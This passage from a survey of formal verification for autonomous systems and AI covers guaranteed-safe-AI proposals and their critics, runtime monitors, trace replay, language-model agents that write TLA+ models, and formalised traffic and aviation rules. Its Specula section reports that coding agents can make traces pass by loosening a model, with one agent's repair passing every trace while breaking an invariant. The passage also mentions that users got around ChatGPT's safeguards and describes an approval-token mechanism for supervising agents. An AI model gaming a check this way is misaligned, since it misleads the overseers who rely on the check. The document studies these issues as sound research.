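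Fetzer was right that no deduction can establish the assumptions *A* that link a model to a machine. The proof can still have value, because engineers can support *A* with tests, as they do for a bridge. However, the evidence from seL4 and CompCert concerns the part that Barwise considered easy, and it provides little support for assumptions about pedestrians.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious current proposal takes on the hard part directly. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that developers of powerful AI systems should have to show a quantitative safety guarantee, because testing can miss serious failures. They point out that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, after months of evaluation. A guaranteed safe system would need three components:

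- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which describes which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof or a bound on the probability of a violation.

The world model should cover every effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate those effects. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 (no model) to level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world and no model is needed. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, level 3 is a causal model that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model proven to be a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. One system can mix levels, for example with a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of society.

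One objection to such proofs is that the world is too complex to model. One answer is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* in each step, a policy that is safe in the model is safe in reality for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. This guarantee weakens as the number of steps grows. With one step per second and an *ε* of one in a million, it falls to 92% after a day and about 7% after thirty days.

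The second answer is that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This is the weakest of the three answers, because a safety proof needs a model that is accurate for every action the system might take, while a system carrying out a plan needs one that is accurate only along a single path and can correct itself as it goes. The third answer is that any approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, but the assumptions may still be false.

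To account for human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours and proving the system safe for all of them, as König and colleagues did for the other cars on the highway. In both cases, the problem is deciding how much behaviour to exclude.

### The critics and the answers

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that no engineered system today comes with a proof about its behaviour in the physical world. Engineers used a formal tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the tool checked only for faults in the code. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect code would leave about 80% of the risk.

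His other objections concern models and data. To predict whether a new virus is harmful, he says, one would have to simulate a human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Nobody could supply the starting data either. Researchers at Google needed 1.4 petabytes to map about a millionth of a human brain. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes the same point about biology and estimates the missing knowledge at "a thousand years of progress".

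Part of this criticism does not apply to the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, because Dickson mostly attacks proofs that failure is impossible, and they also accept bounds on its probability. One commenter on his essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that nobody needs to simulate a body to build a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal, replied in the comments that the aim is to design systems that people can verify, rather than verify existing ones. He wants to start with infrastructure, such as cryptography and the hardware that AI runs on.

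Another commenter accepted that a program can carry a proof of its own behaviour, but doubted that anyone could prove it harmless to everything else. A program might send a series of ordinary requests that happen to trigger an unknown bug in an old database server on the internet. To rule this out, the prover would need a model of every system the program might reach. The same objection applies to a coding agent with internet access. Omohundro's answer is to secure the servers instead, but that works only once somebody has replaced the old ones.

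Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, considers the limits fundamental, partly because even simplified versions of the problem of having a system check the meaning of its own behaviour are NP-complete. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly. This is a weaker obstacle than it sounds, since solvers handle many large NP-complete problems in practice.

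Omohundro also passed on a forecast that AI would reach the level of a human PhD at proving theorems by 2026, which he expected to "open the floodgates" for safety. The forecast itself has come true, as AI systems have proved famous open conjectures and written proofs that the proof checker Lean accepts. Proofs that took people hundreds of hours, like the one for ACAS X, should take much less work. But a better prover helps mainly with the verifier, and Dickson's objections are about the world model.

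In 2026, closed-loop proofs about learned controllers still covered only small systems, as the comparison by Akinwande and colleagues showed. Another approach is to extract the algorithm a network has learned and verify that instead of the network. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a program that works out how a small network adds numbers and rewrites the algorithm in Python. A proof in Dafny, a verification language, then shows that the code adds all numbers correctly, not just those in the training data. As with the decision tree for the corridor robot, the proof covers only the extracted code.

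Addition is a favourable case because it has an exact specification and needs no world model. The DNA synthesiser is closer to the dangers that worry both sides. A machine that checks every order against a list of known pathogens could be proved never to make any of them, but the proof would not cover a new virus missing from the list.

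## How can one tell whether the model matches the running system?

Engineers can look for mismatches between a model and the running system in two ways. They can use a runtime monitor to watch for events that the environment model rules out, or record what the system did and check whether the model allows it. A third check needs only the model. Engineers plant a known fault in it and see whether the verification tool finds the fault. This shows only that the tool can report a violation, but it is useful because a broken tool can also return "true".

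### A cruise control and its driver

Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, generate the environment model and the monitor from a single description, so the monitor watches for exactly the events that the proof left out. Their example is a cruise control, written as an agent with beliefs and goals. It receives four yes-or-no facts: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking, and whether the driver is accelerating. The specification concerns what the car believes:

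□(*safe* ⇒ □◇(*safe* ∨ *braking*)).

Once the car has believed that it is safe, it must keep returning to a state in which it believes that it is safe or that it is braking.

Without assumptions, the environment can supply any of the 16 combinations of facts after each action. Ferrando and colleagues then assumed that the driver never brakes and accelerates at the same time, and accelerates only when it is safe. Ten combinations satisfy both assumptions.

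| Environment model | States searched | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Any combination, model written by hand | 4,906 | 32 min 17 s |
| Any combination, model generated from the description | 4,906 | 30 min 37 s |
| Two assumptions about the driver | 1,677 | 8 min 22 s |

The original program meets the specification in all three cases, but it overrides the driver. It ignores the accelerator when conditions are unsafe, and it brakes even if the driver is trying to speed up. Many people think an autonomous car should not do this, so Ferrando and colleagues removed both restrictions. The new program passes under the two assumptions but fails in the unrestricted environment, because a driver who keeps accelerating in an unsafe situation prevents the car from ever braking.

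They then ran the new program in a motorway simulator, where the driver can accelerate at any time, and found that a driver could cause a crash by accelerating in unsafe conditions. As soon as this unsafe acceleration happened, the monitor reported an error and identified the event that the description did not allow. From then on, the car was in what Ferrando and colleagues call an "unverified state".

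### After the assumption has failed

The monitor's report does not make the car brake, and it does not always mean danger. Ferrando and colleagues note, for example, that pressing both pedals at once breaks an assumption but might be harmless.

Dennis lists three possible responses: log the violation, hand control to a human, or enter a fail-safe mode. She doesn't say which to choose, and the choice is hard here because handing control to the driver is useless when the driver is causing the danger, and a fail-safe mode that brakes would override the driver again. The monitor is more useful during testing, when developers can still drop the false assumption and repeat the check, which the new program would then fail, as it should.

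A monitor is also limited to the information it receives. This one gets its facts from another program, which derives them from sensor data. If that program wrongly reports that it is safe to accelerate, the driver's acceleration breaks no assumption, so the monitor reports no violation. The TaxiNet monitor, computed from a weakest assumption, has a similar limitation because it relies on the network's estimates.

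### Turning a proof into a monitor

A hybrid model describes motion as well as drivers, and its description of motion can also be wrong. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) gives the example of someone who takes a proved model of a bouncing ball and renames the file "car". The proof still succeeds, but this doesn't make any car safer.

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) introduced a way to derive a monitor from a hybrid model already proved safe. The monitor is a formula that relates the values measured before a step to those measured after it. If the measurements satisfy the formula, the model contains a step from the first state to the second. The safety proof covers every step in the model, so it covers this one.

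For the corridor robot, the formula is simply the transition relation:

*d*′ = *d* − *v* ∧ (*v*′ = 0 ∨ (*v*′ = 1 ∧ *d*′ ≥ 2)).

A hybrid model contains differential equations and free choices, so ModelPlex uses the rules of differential dynamic logic to derive a formula that a computer can evaluate with ordinary arithmetic.

The part of the formula about *v*′ concerns the controller, so software can check it before the command reaches the motors and replace a bad command with a safe one. The part about *d*′ concerns physics, and nobody can check it until the robot has moved. Suppose the robot has stopped one tile from the wall and then slides on a wet floor. The measured step goes from (1,0) to (0,0), whereas the model requires *d*′ = 1. The monitor detects the mismatch just as the robot hits the wall. An earlier slide in the middle of the corridor would have given a useful warning.

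In *VeriPhy* (2018), Bohrer, Tan and colleagues extended the chain of proofs from the model down to the executable controller and tested the result on robot hardware. Safety then depends on whether the physical environment behaves as modelled, which the monitors check during operation. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) adapts ModelPlex to systems whose sensors do not reveal the full state.

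### A neural network in a highway simulator

The method also works for a controller whose workings nobody can interpret, because the monitor needs only its inputs and outputs. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) applied it to a neural network that controls a car's speed behind another car. In 1,000 simulated runs in which the lead car made an emergency stop, the network crashed 996 times without a monitor. Its training had included few such stops. With a monitor that replaced unsafe actions with braking, it never crashed. All runs began in states from which braking could still prevent a collision.

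Much of the work dealt with differences between the model and the simulator. The networks supplied with the simulator had a "brake" action that lowered the car's target speed by one step. If the car was travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, this action lowered the target to 15 m/s, so the car still sped up. Prebet and colleagues therefore trained a new network that commands braking and acceleration directly.

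They also tested a shield, which picks the safe action the network ranks highest. It normally intervenes only while the surroundings behave as modelled. The simulator departed from the model so often that the shield would have been inactive most of the time, so they checked only whether the car was still inside the proved invariant. The shielded car never crashed either, but because of this change, that result rests more on the experiment than on the proof.

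A mismatch does not show which side is wrong. With a second network, Prebet and colleagues found 221 simulated crashes that happened even when the car braked at once. Their proof rules out such crashes. The simulator was at fault this time because it calculated motion in coarse time steps. Such crashes disappeared when the steps were finer.

### How much of Autoware's driving fits a proved model

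*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) measures the mismatch between model and running system in Autoware, a full open-source platform for autonomous driving. It covers the component that computes steering and acceleration to follow a planned series of waypoints. Autoware's calculations were too complicated to prove things about directly, so Ishii used a simpler model in which the car heads for one waypoint and the controller may choose any curve and acceleration within certain limits.

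Ishii used KeYmaera X to prove that the modelled car stays within a margin *ε* of an arc to the waypoint and has roughly the right speed if it gets there. A second proof shows that some choice of commands always brings it there. Ishii then set up 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo and ran them in two simulators, a simple one and AWSIM, which has a physics engine. A script cut the logs into windows, each ending when the car reached or passed its first waypoint, and checked whether every step met the model's conditions. The table shows the results for two values of *ε*, with a speed tolerance of 0.8 m/s.

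| Simulator and margin | Start outside the model | Conditions met, waypoint reached | Conditions met, waypoint missed | Conditions broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, 0.2 m | 9.4% | 83.9% | 0% | 6.8% |
| AWSIM, 0.2 m | 11.2% | 77.3% | 0% | 11.5% |
| Simple, 0.05 m | 9.5% | 63.9% | 0% | 26.7% |
| AWSIM, 0.05 m | 12.7% | 43.7% | 0% | 43.6% |

With a margin of 20 centimetres, the proved model accounts for about four-fifths of the windows, and the proofs do not apply to the rest. Some steps broke the conditions because the logged acceleration reached 2.5 m/s² in either direction, although the software was set to limit it to 1 m/s² and the model allowed 1.5 m/s².

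No car that met the conditions missed its waypoint in any of the 42 combinations of margin and speed tolerance. This test result is encouraging, but the proof does not guarantee it, because it shows only that suitable commands exist. The percentages also exclude tasks that produced no logs because planning or control failed, 7 in the simple simulator and 19 in AWSIM. The model contains no other road users, so a car could conform to it and still hit one. Ishii analysed the logs after the runs, but considers the monitor light enough to use while driving.

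### Replaying traces

For software with discrete steps, engineers can use a model checker to compare the model with the running system. *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications* (2024) describes this method for models written in TLA+, a language widely used for systems of cooperating computers. Programmers add statements to the code that log each operation and the variables it changes. The model checker TLC then searches for a path through the model that matches the log, and can fill in values that the log leaves out.

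Suppose the corridor robot logs (5,0), (5,1), (4,1), (3,1), (2,1), (1,0). The correct model contains this path, so the trace passes. If the last entry were (1,1), TLC would reject the trace, because the model does not let the robot keep rolling on the last tile. Rejection would prove that the robot and the model differ, but acceptance proves much less. A robot with the faulty braking threshold may keep rolling, but if its log ends after the first five states, the trace passes and nobody notices the fault. The 2024 paper therefore offers no formal guarantee, even for a thoroughly verified model, but reports that the method is very useful for finding discrepancies.

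Replay can show that a model lacks some traces of the real system, but not that it allows too many. If the robot's model let *d* and *v* jump to any value, every log would pass, even one from a different robot. To find out whether a trace of the model can happen in reality, engineers have to try to reproduce it outside the model, as König and colleagues did when they replayed their two crashes in a driving simulator.

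### One million traces and a few planted faults

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, July 2026) combines replay with planted faults. It is about Antahkarana, open-source software that runs AI agents and can change some of its own rules. Its central safety property is that no action takes effect without a single-use token, which a control component issues only after approving that action. Soni modelled this mechanism and checked all 291 reachable states. The property held in every state, as did two others: a token works only once, and an agent does nothing after a supervisor has stopped it.

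To show that the checker can fail, Soni broke the model in three ways. The checker returned the shortest counterexample each time.

| Planted fault | Steps in the counterexample |
|---|---|
| An action takes effect without a token | 4 |
| An agent acts after the supervisor has stopped it | 8 |
| An agent uses a token twice | 5 |

These broken models are part of the software's automatic tests, so a later change that stopped the checker from catching one of these faults would fail a test. Later releases added more models, and the checkers now have to reject 40 planted faults in total. This protects well against vacuous proofs, but the tests cover only faults that Soni thought of, and all of them are in the models. A correct model with an excellent checker can still describe software that differs from what is running. To test the match, an engineer would have to plant a fault in the code, record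 a run and check whether the model rejects the trace.

The software also replays traces through the model, and a release fails if the model rejects one. Soni reports that the model accepted one million synthetic traces and rejected a hand-made trace in which an action bypassed the control component. The accepted traces are weak evidence that the model fits the code. A program generated them to be legal, so their acceptance shows that the generator's rules match the model's. More of these traces would not reveal a mistake that both contain. The model has only 291 states, so most of the traces must also repeat behaviour that others already cover. A few hundred logs from real use, including crashes, timeouts and lost messages, would probably be better evidence of the fit.

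Soni acknowledges that replay and monitoring narrow the gap between model and code but do not close it, that the live monitors only sample events, and that all the results come from the project's own tests. The model also leaves out the learned component that scores how risky an action is.

### Can a language model write the model?

A formal model of existing code can take experts months to write, so researchers have tried to hand the job to language models. Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, test this on eleven pieces of ordinary software, from a 213-line lock in an operating system to the 5,360 lines with which ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates servers, elects a leader. A language model gets the code and has to write a TLA+ model of it. The benchmark then scores four things:

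- syntax: whether the text is valid TLA+;
- execution: how much of the model TLC can run without errors;
- conformance: how many of the code's logged actions the model reproduces without a mismatch;
- invariants: whether the model satisfies properties that the system should have.

The syntax score is a poor guide to the conformance score. The benchmark's developers reran it with newer language models and reported the results in an article for SIGOPS, a professional group for operating-systems research. Syntax scores were nearly perfect, but the leading models averaged only about 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants. When the team asked Claude to model Etcd, a distributed database, the result looked polished but closely followed the appendix of the paper that introduced the protocol Etcd uses. It contained very little specific to Etcd.

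Claude Sonnet's model of ZooKeeper shows how such textbook answers can be wrong. In the real code, a server's new vote replaces its old one. The model kept both, so it reached states that ZooKeeper never enters, which can produce false alarms. When a real server receives a message from a later election round, it advances its round counter and then processes the message. The model rejected such messages, so it lacked states that occur in every election, which can hide real faults.

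To find errors like these, the developers cut each log into single steps and test each one separately, which gives a pass rate for each action. The result still depends on what the logs contain. In one run, an action for acquiring a lock had no pass rate because the recorded program had never used it.

### Specula

*Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which coding agents write a model, log the real program's behaviour, replay the recorded traces against the model and repair it until they pass. The danger is that an agent can make the traces pass by loosening the model. For example, a model of an election that lets every server vote for anyone accepts every recorded election, even when the code followed strict rules.

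Specula therefore also checks each repaired model against invariants. In one case, an agent changed a model of a replicated log so that an incoming message always overwrote the end of a server's log. All the traces passed, but the model checker found that a delayed message could delete an entry the servers had already agreed on. The correct repair overwrites entries only where they conflict.

Cheng and colleagues used SysMoBench's four measures to compare Specula with a plain coding agent on five systems, including the database MongoDB.

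| System | Syntax | Execution | Conformance | Invariants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, plain agent | 100% | 79% | 70% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with standard TLA+ tools | 100% | 82% | 75% | 82% |
| Specula with Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Specula with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Specula with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95% | 56% | 51% | 17% |

Standard tools for checking TLA+ hardly helped, because the agents already knew the language. What they lacked was feedback from the running code.

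A model with a conformance score of 100% has reproduced every logged action, but it can still differ from the running system. When Specula finds a violation, it tries to reproduce it in the real program. Of the violations that reached this stage, 47.5% were real bugs and 48.8% led to corrections of the model or its invariants, even though the models had already passed replay. Reproduction catches these modelling mistakes, but it cannot reveal a bug that the model leaves out. Cheng and colleagues accept that they cannot guarantee a complete model.

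The system works very well for finding bugs. It found 249 in 48 open-source projects, 207 of them new. Developers had confirmed 68 of the 89 that the team reported. One was a deadlock that had gone unnoticed for at least five years in a library of the widely used compiler GCC. A complete check took a median of 3.7 hours and cost a median of $57.

All 48 projects are ordinary software, such as databases, network software and libraries for parallel programs. Their logs can record the program's true state because it consists of variables in memory. A car's log contains estimates of where other cars were, so if the sensors missed a cyclist, the cyclist won't be in the log, and the trace may still fit the model perfectly. Specula's results are therefore good evidence that agents can model the code of a driving planner or an agent's workflow, but little evidence about models of traffic, weather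 or people.

### A model that fits the expected answers

In *PAT-Agent*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have language models write formal models of systems from plain-English descriptions. The systems include a car, but only as a written description. The user also lists properties and states whether each should be true. A model checker called PAT tests these properties, and a language model revises the formal model until the results match the user's answers. This succeeded for all 40 systems within five rounds of repair, compared with 75% before any repair. Single language models without the planning and repair stages succeeded for between 37.5% and 52.5%.

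In the car example, the user expects that the car can never drive without its owner inside. PAT found a trace in which the owner gets in, starts the engine and gets out, and then the car drives off. The suggested repair is to let the car start driving only if the owner is inside.

This repair is a useful correction to the design of a new car, but it could be a serious mistake in a model of an existing one. If the real car can drive off without its owner, the first model was right and the repair has removed a true counterexample. The 100% success rate measures agreement with the user's expectations, and only a trace from the real car could show whether those expectations are true.

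## What can a formal model show about compliance with laws and standards?

Even a model that matches the running system perfectly doesn't show that the system obeys the law. A model checker compares the model with a formula, whereas a court or an approval authority applies a text in ordinary language. To conclude from a verification result that a company complies with the law, one needs four separate claims. The table lists them for an automated car that must keep a legal distance from the vehicle in front.

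| Claim | Evidence it needs | Does verification supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model satisfies the formula | a proof, or an exhaustive search that finds no violation | yes |
| The formula captures the rule | legal analysis, court rulings, review by lawyers, trials on recorded traffic | in part, for example by exposing rules that contradict each other |
| The car matches the model | replayed traces, road tests, runtime monitors | in part, for example by turning the model into a monitor |
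| The manufacturer has met its legal duties | audits, documents, incident reports, an authority's decision | no |

Any one of these claims can be false while the others are true. For example, a proof may show that the modelled car always keeps a gap of 11 metres, and the real car may do so too, but if a court decides that the law required 40 metres, the formula did not capture the rule. A manufacturer whose cars never break a traffic rule can still break the law by failing to report incidents.

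### Turning a traffic rule into a formula

German traffic law requires a driver, "as a rule", to stay far enough behind another vehicle to stop safely even if that vehicle brakes suddenly. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues turned this and eight other motorway rules into formulas. They first collected the relevant statutes, court decisions and lawyers' advice. They then restated each rule in precise but ordinary language so that lawyers could check it. Finally, they defined its terms mathematically and combined them into a formula.

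A useful pattern for such formulas comes from Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, who write every rule as □(premise ⇒ conclusion). The premise describes when the rule applies, and the conclusion describes what the driver must then do. For the distance rule, a first attempt is

□(*same lane* ∧ *in front* ⇒ *safe distance*),

where the terms relate the automated car to one other vehicle. The car has to satisfy the formula for every vehicle within range of its sensors.

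This version would put the automated car in the wrong whenever another driver pulled in just ahead of it. Maierhofer and colleagues therefore add an exception. If a vehicle cuts in and makes the gap too small, the automated car has three seconds from the start of the cut-in to restore the distance. Exceptions go into the premise with a "not" in front of them, which gives

□(*same lane* ∧ *in front* ∧ ¬O₍₀,₃₎(*cut-in* ∧ P ¬*cut-in*) ⇒ *safe distance*).

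Two operators here refer to the past. P means "at the previous step", so *cut-in* ∧ P ¬*cut-in* is true only at the moment a cut-in begins. O₍₀,₃₎ means "at some moment in the last three seconds". Without the condition P ¬*cut-in*, the three seconds would restart at every moment of the cut-in, and a vehicle that straddled the lane marking for ten seconds would suspend the rule for thirteen.

The terms still need definitions that a computer can evaluate. A vehicle is cutting in if it occupies more than one lane, including the automated car's, and its position and direction show that it is moving into that lane. The formula for the safe distance has the same form as the RSS one, but assumes that the automated car does not accelerate during its response time. Maierhofer and colleagues set the automated car's braking to 10 m/s², that of the vehicle ahead to 10.5 m/s² and the response time to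 0.3 seconds. If both vehicles travel at 30 m/s, the automated car covers 9 metres before it reacts and 45 while braking, and the vehicle ahead covers 42.9, so the required gap is about 11 metres. The RSS example, with weaker brakes and a slower response, required 83 metres at the same speed, and the law specifies neither distance.

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 30 m/s when another vehicle at the same speed pulls in 8 metres ahead. For three seconds the formula imposes no requirement. If the automated car slows gently, at 1 m/s², the gap grows to 12.5 metres by then. Its lower speed also cuts the required distance to about 2 metres, so the car easily complies.

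The formula, however, is more lenient than the plain-language version, which excuses a gap only if the cut-in made it too small. The formula suspends the rule for three seconds, whoever is to blame. If a vehicle pulls in with plenty of room and the automated car then speeds up and gets too close, the automated car still complies as long as it drops back within the three seconds. A model checker cannot detect this difference because its input is only the formula, but a lawyer could find it by comparing the two versions.

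When the law is translated into formal rules, a theorem prover can check whether a distance formula achieves the law's stated purpose of stopping without a collision, for given braking values. In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017) wrote rules with abstract terms such as "safe distance", then used the theorem prover Isabelle to replace each term with a verified definition and generate a monitor from the result.

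### How often human drivers break the formulas

Maierhofer and colleagues tested their formulas on more than 2,500 recorded vehicles, each followed for several seconds. Most of the recordings came from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways.

| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.92% |
| Keep to the speed limits | 77.92% |
| Do not brake hard without reason | 94.93% |
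| Do not drive faster than traffic to the left | 99.17% |
| Do not impede traffic | 99.79% |
| Do not stop | 100% |
| Do not turn round or reverse | 100% |
| Leave an emergency lane in congestion | 100% |
| All of these rules | 36.56% |

Of the vehicles, 63% broke at least one rule. The violation rates for the separate rules add up to about 65%, so very few vehicles can have broken two. Most drivers who followed too closely did not also drive too fast.

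These figures measure violations of the formulas, and they would change with different braking values. The chosen values favour the drivers because they assume excellent brakes and a very short reaction time. With more cautious values, there would probably be many more violations of the distance rule. Longer recordings would also give each driver more opportunities to break a rule. The scores of 100% are weak evidence of compliance, because the situations in which drivers might break those three rules did not occur in the recordings.

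Recorded traffic can also be used to test the formulas themselves. Esterle and colleagues found errors in their own definitions when they ran them on a public dataset. If a formula flags a driver who did nothing wrong, its definitions need correcting. But drivers break rules so often that somebody has to check, for each kind of violation, whether the driver broke the rule or the formula is wrong. *Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules* criticises earlier formal rule sets, including both of these, for too little verification of this kind.

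### Words that force a choice

According to Maierhofer and colleagues, legislators leave traffic rules vague because courts must be able to judge a case even when there is little evidence of exactly what happened. But a computer needs numbers, so whoever writes the formula has to choose them.

| Idea in the law | Chosen meaning | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|
| "substantially higher" speed when overtaking | at least 10 km/h faster | Esterle and colleagues |
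| returning to the right "as soon as possible" | not returning before the distance is safe | Esterle and colleagues |
| driving so slowly that it impedes traffic | at least 54 km/h below the speed the conditions allow | Maierhofer and colleagues |
| congestion | at least three vehicles ahead in the lane at 10 km/h or less | Maierhofer and colleagues |

The figure of 10 km/h comes from court rulings about lorries. Esterle and colleagues apply it to cars because they found no other value. Their version of the duty to return "as soon as possible" only forbids returning too early. A car that never moves back therefore satisfies it, although that car may break the separate rule about keeping right.

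Different researchers can also give the same words different meanings. The table's rule about impeding traffic allows any speed above 66 km/h on a road where 120 km/h is possible. Esterle and colleagues describe an alternative that compares the car's speed with the average speed of the traffic around it. A car travelling at 70 km/h among others at 115 km/h passes the first test but could fail the second. German traffic law also doesn't define "overtaking". Some researchers took it to mean changing lanes, passing and moving back, but courts have ruled that passing is enough. A car that stays in the right-hand lane and passes a slower one to its left has overtaken under the courts' definition but not under the researchers'.

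Rules sometimes conflict. On German motorways, traffic on the main carriageway has right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers in the continuing lane must let the others in one at a time. Esterle and colleagues conclude that these two rules contradict each other, because the law does not make the second an exception to the first. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes translating rules into timed automata, which are transition systems with clocks, and running them side by side to detect such conflicts. A tool could then show that no car can obey both rules, but not which rule should take priority.

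Words such as "reasonable" and "careful" are harder still, because they describe a person's judgement. RSS and IEEE 2846 turn part of "reasonable" into assumptions about other road users, but somebody still has to choose the values. In May 2026, the United Kingdom proposed guidance on the phrase "competent and careful human driver", the benchmark in new UN rules. Manufacturers would have to explain how they apply the phrase, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). They could compare the car with a model of a reference driver or define the behaviour they expect. The choice matters because a reference driver copied from average traffic in the motorway recordings would often follow too closely to count as careful.

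### A pilot program and the Rules of the Air

Pilots must follow written rules too, and regulators also expect them to use good judgement. In 2014, Webster, Cameron and colleagues checked a program that makes the pilot's decisions in a simulated unmanned aircraft (*Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*). The program is a rational agent, like Dennis's two-rule example.

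Webster and colleagues checked 23 properties. Eight come from the Rules of the Air, which are part of British aviation law, and 15 from "airmanship", the behaviour people expect of a competent pilot beyond the written rules. They developed the airmanship requirements, such as checking the fuel before taxiing, by interviewing experts. They point out that good airmanship can mean breaking a written rule when that is the safest course.

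The translation into logic loses a good deal. One rule requires two aircraft that approach head-on to turn right. Another requires the commander to take all possible measures to avoid a collision, and a third forbids flying dangerously close to other aircraft. All three become the same formula:

□(B *intruder* ⇒ ◇ B *emergency avoidance*).

B means "the agent believes that". The formula requires that whenever the agent believes another aircraft is on a collision course, it eventually believes it has switched to emergency avoidance. It doesn't cover turning right, because Webster and colleagues assume a separate route planner handles that. They also assume that the sensors detect every intruder and that the flight controls follow the planned route. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so an agent that reacted far too late would still satisfy the formula. Webster and colleagues note some model checkers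 can handle deadlines, such as five seconds.

The checks found a dangerous error. One airmanship property requires the agent to delete every fuel reading eventually, so that it never holds two conflicting ones. The model checker found a violation in under six minutes. The agent received fuel readings at three points in a flight but deleted them at only two, so the reading from before take-off remained. Near the end of a flight, the agent might have used that reading and approved a route that needed more fuel than the aircraft had. Simulated flights had missed the error because the aircraft always carried enough fuel. After a one-line correction, the full check took almost two hours and found no violation.

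Webster and colleagues needed a more detailed environment model, with positions and speeds, to check the rule that aircraft must stay at least 500 feet apart. They modelled one head-on encounter and varied the range of the aircraft's sensor from 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre. The model satisfied the rule at every range tested. They then compared the model with a flight simulator for the longest sensor range.

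| Description of the encounter | Closest distance |
|---|---|
| First model, with instant turns | 1,129 feet |
| Revised model, with gradual turns | 929 feet |
| Flight simulator | 820 feet |

Both models overestimate the distance, which is the unsafe direction for an error. In this encounter, 820 feet still leaves a good margin. But if the revised model had shown a closest distance of 550 feet, the same 109-foot error would have put the simulated aircraft inside the limit.

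Adding detail to the environment model can also reduce what a check covers. If the model represents an intruding aircraft as a yes-or-no signal, the model checker tries both values each time the agent reads it. If the model uses positions and speeds, the aircraft may never come near, and the checker then never explores the agent's reaction to it. Webster and colleagues recommend using several environment models with different amounts of detail.

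Webster and colleagues claim only that a regulator such as the UK's Civil Aviation Authority could receive the model checker's results, together with the comparison between model and simulator, as evidence for certification. Before a regulator could accept this evidence, the tool would have to go through "qualification", a formal assessment of whether it is reliable. The researchers also assume that the requirements are known and that the formulas translate them accurately. The three rules that share one formula show how important the second assumption is.

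### What regulators and standards ask for

In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. It voted twice on identical rules because they fall under two international agreements with different members, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists them as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) says the rules were expected to take effect about a month after the vote, but a UN official told the news agency AFP that they would take effect in January 2027. The official may have meant only one of the two regulations.

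Many of the rules' requirements concern the manufacturer's organisation. According to UN News, the manufacturer needs an audited system for managing safety throughout the product's life, and it must monitor and report how its cars perform on the road. It must also show, using simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, that the automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk and complies with traffic rules. UN session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explain that the rules rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft rules by the law firm Sidley, also notes that they set no single measure of performance.

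A safety case contains claims, arguments and supporting evidence, and an approval authority or a designated assessor reviews it, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A manufacturer could offer a proof as evidence in the safety case, although proof is not one of the three kinds of testing that UN News lists. The manufacturer must also show that its virtual test tools are credible. An assessor could reasonably ask for the same assurance about a formal model, and a comparison like the one between Webster and colleagues' model and the flight simulator would provide part of the evidence.

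The EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles similarly combine tests with documents. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), last consolidated in March 2026, requires documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant scenarios throughout its lifetime.

Regulators expect less of systems that only assist a driver. The UN rule on driver assistance accepts that compliance with traffic rules "might not be fully achievable" because the rules are complex and vary between countries. The driver is supposed to make up for this. A driverless car has nobody to do so, so formal traffic rules are much more valuable to its designers.

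The main industry standards for cars cover different kinds of danger. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions in a vehicle's electronics and software. ISO 21448 deals with dangers that arise without a malfunction. The highway planner that ignored the second car ahead is an example, because the software did what its design required. UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should address.

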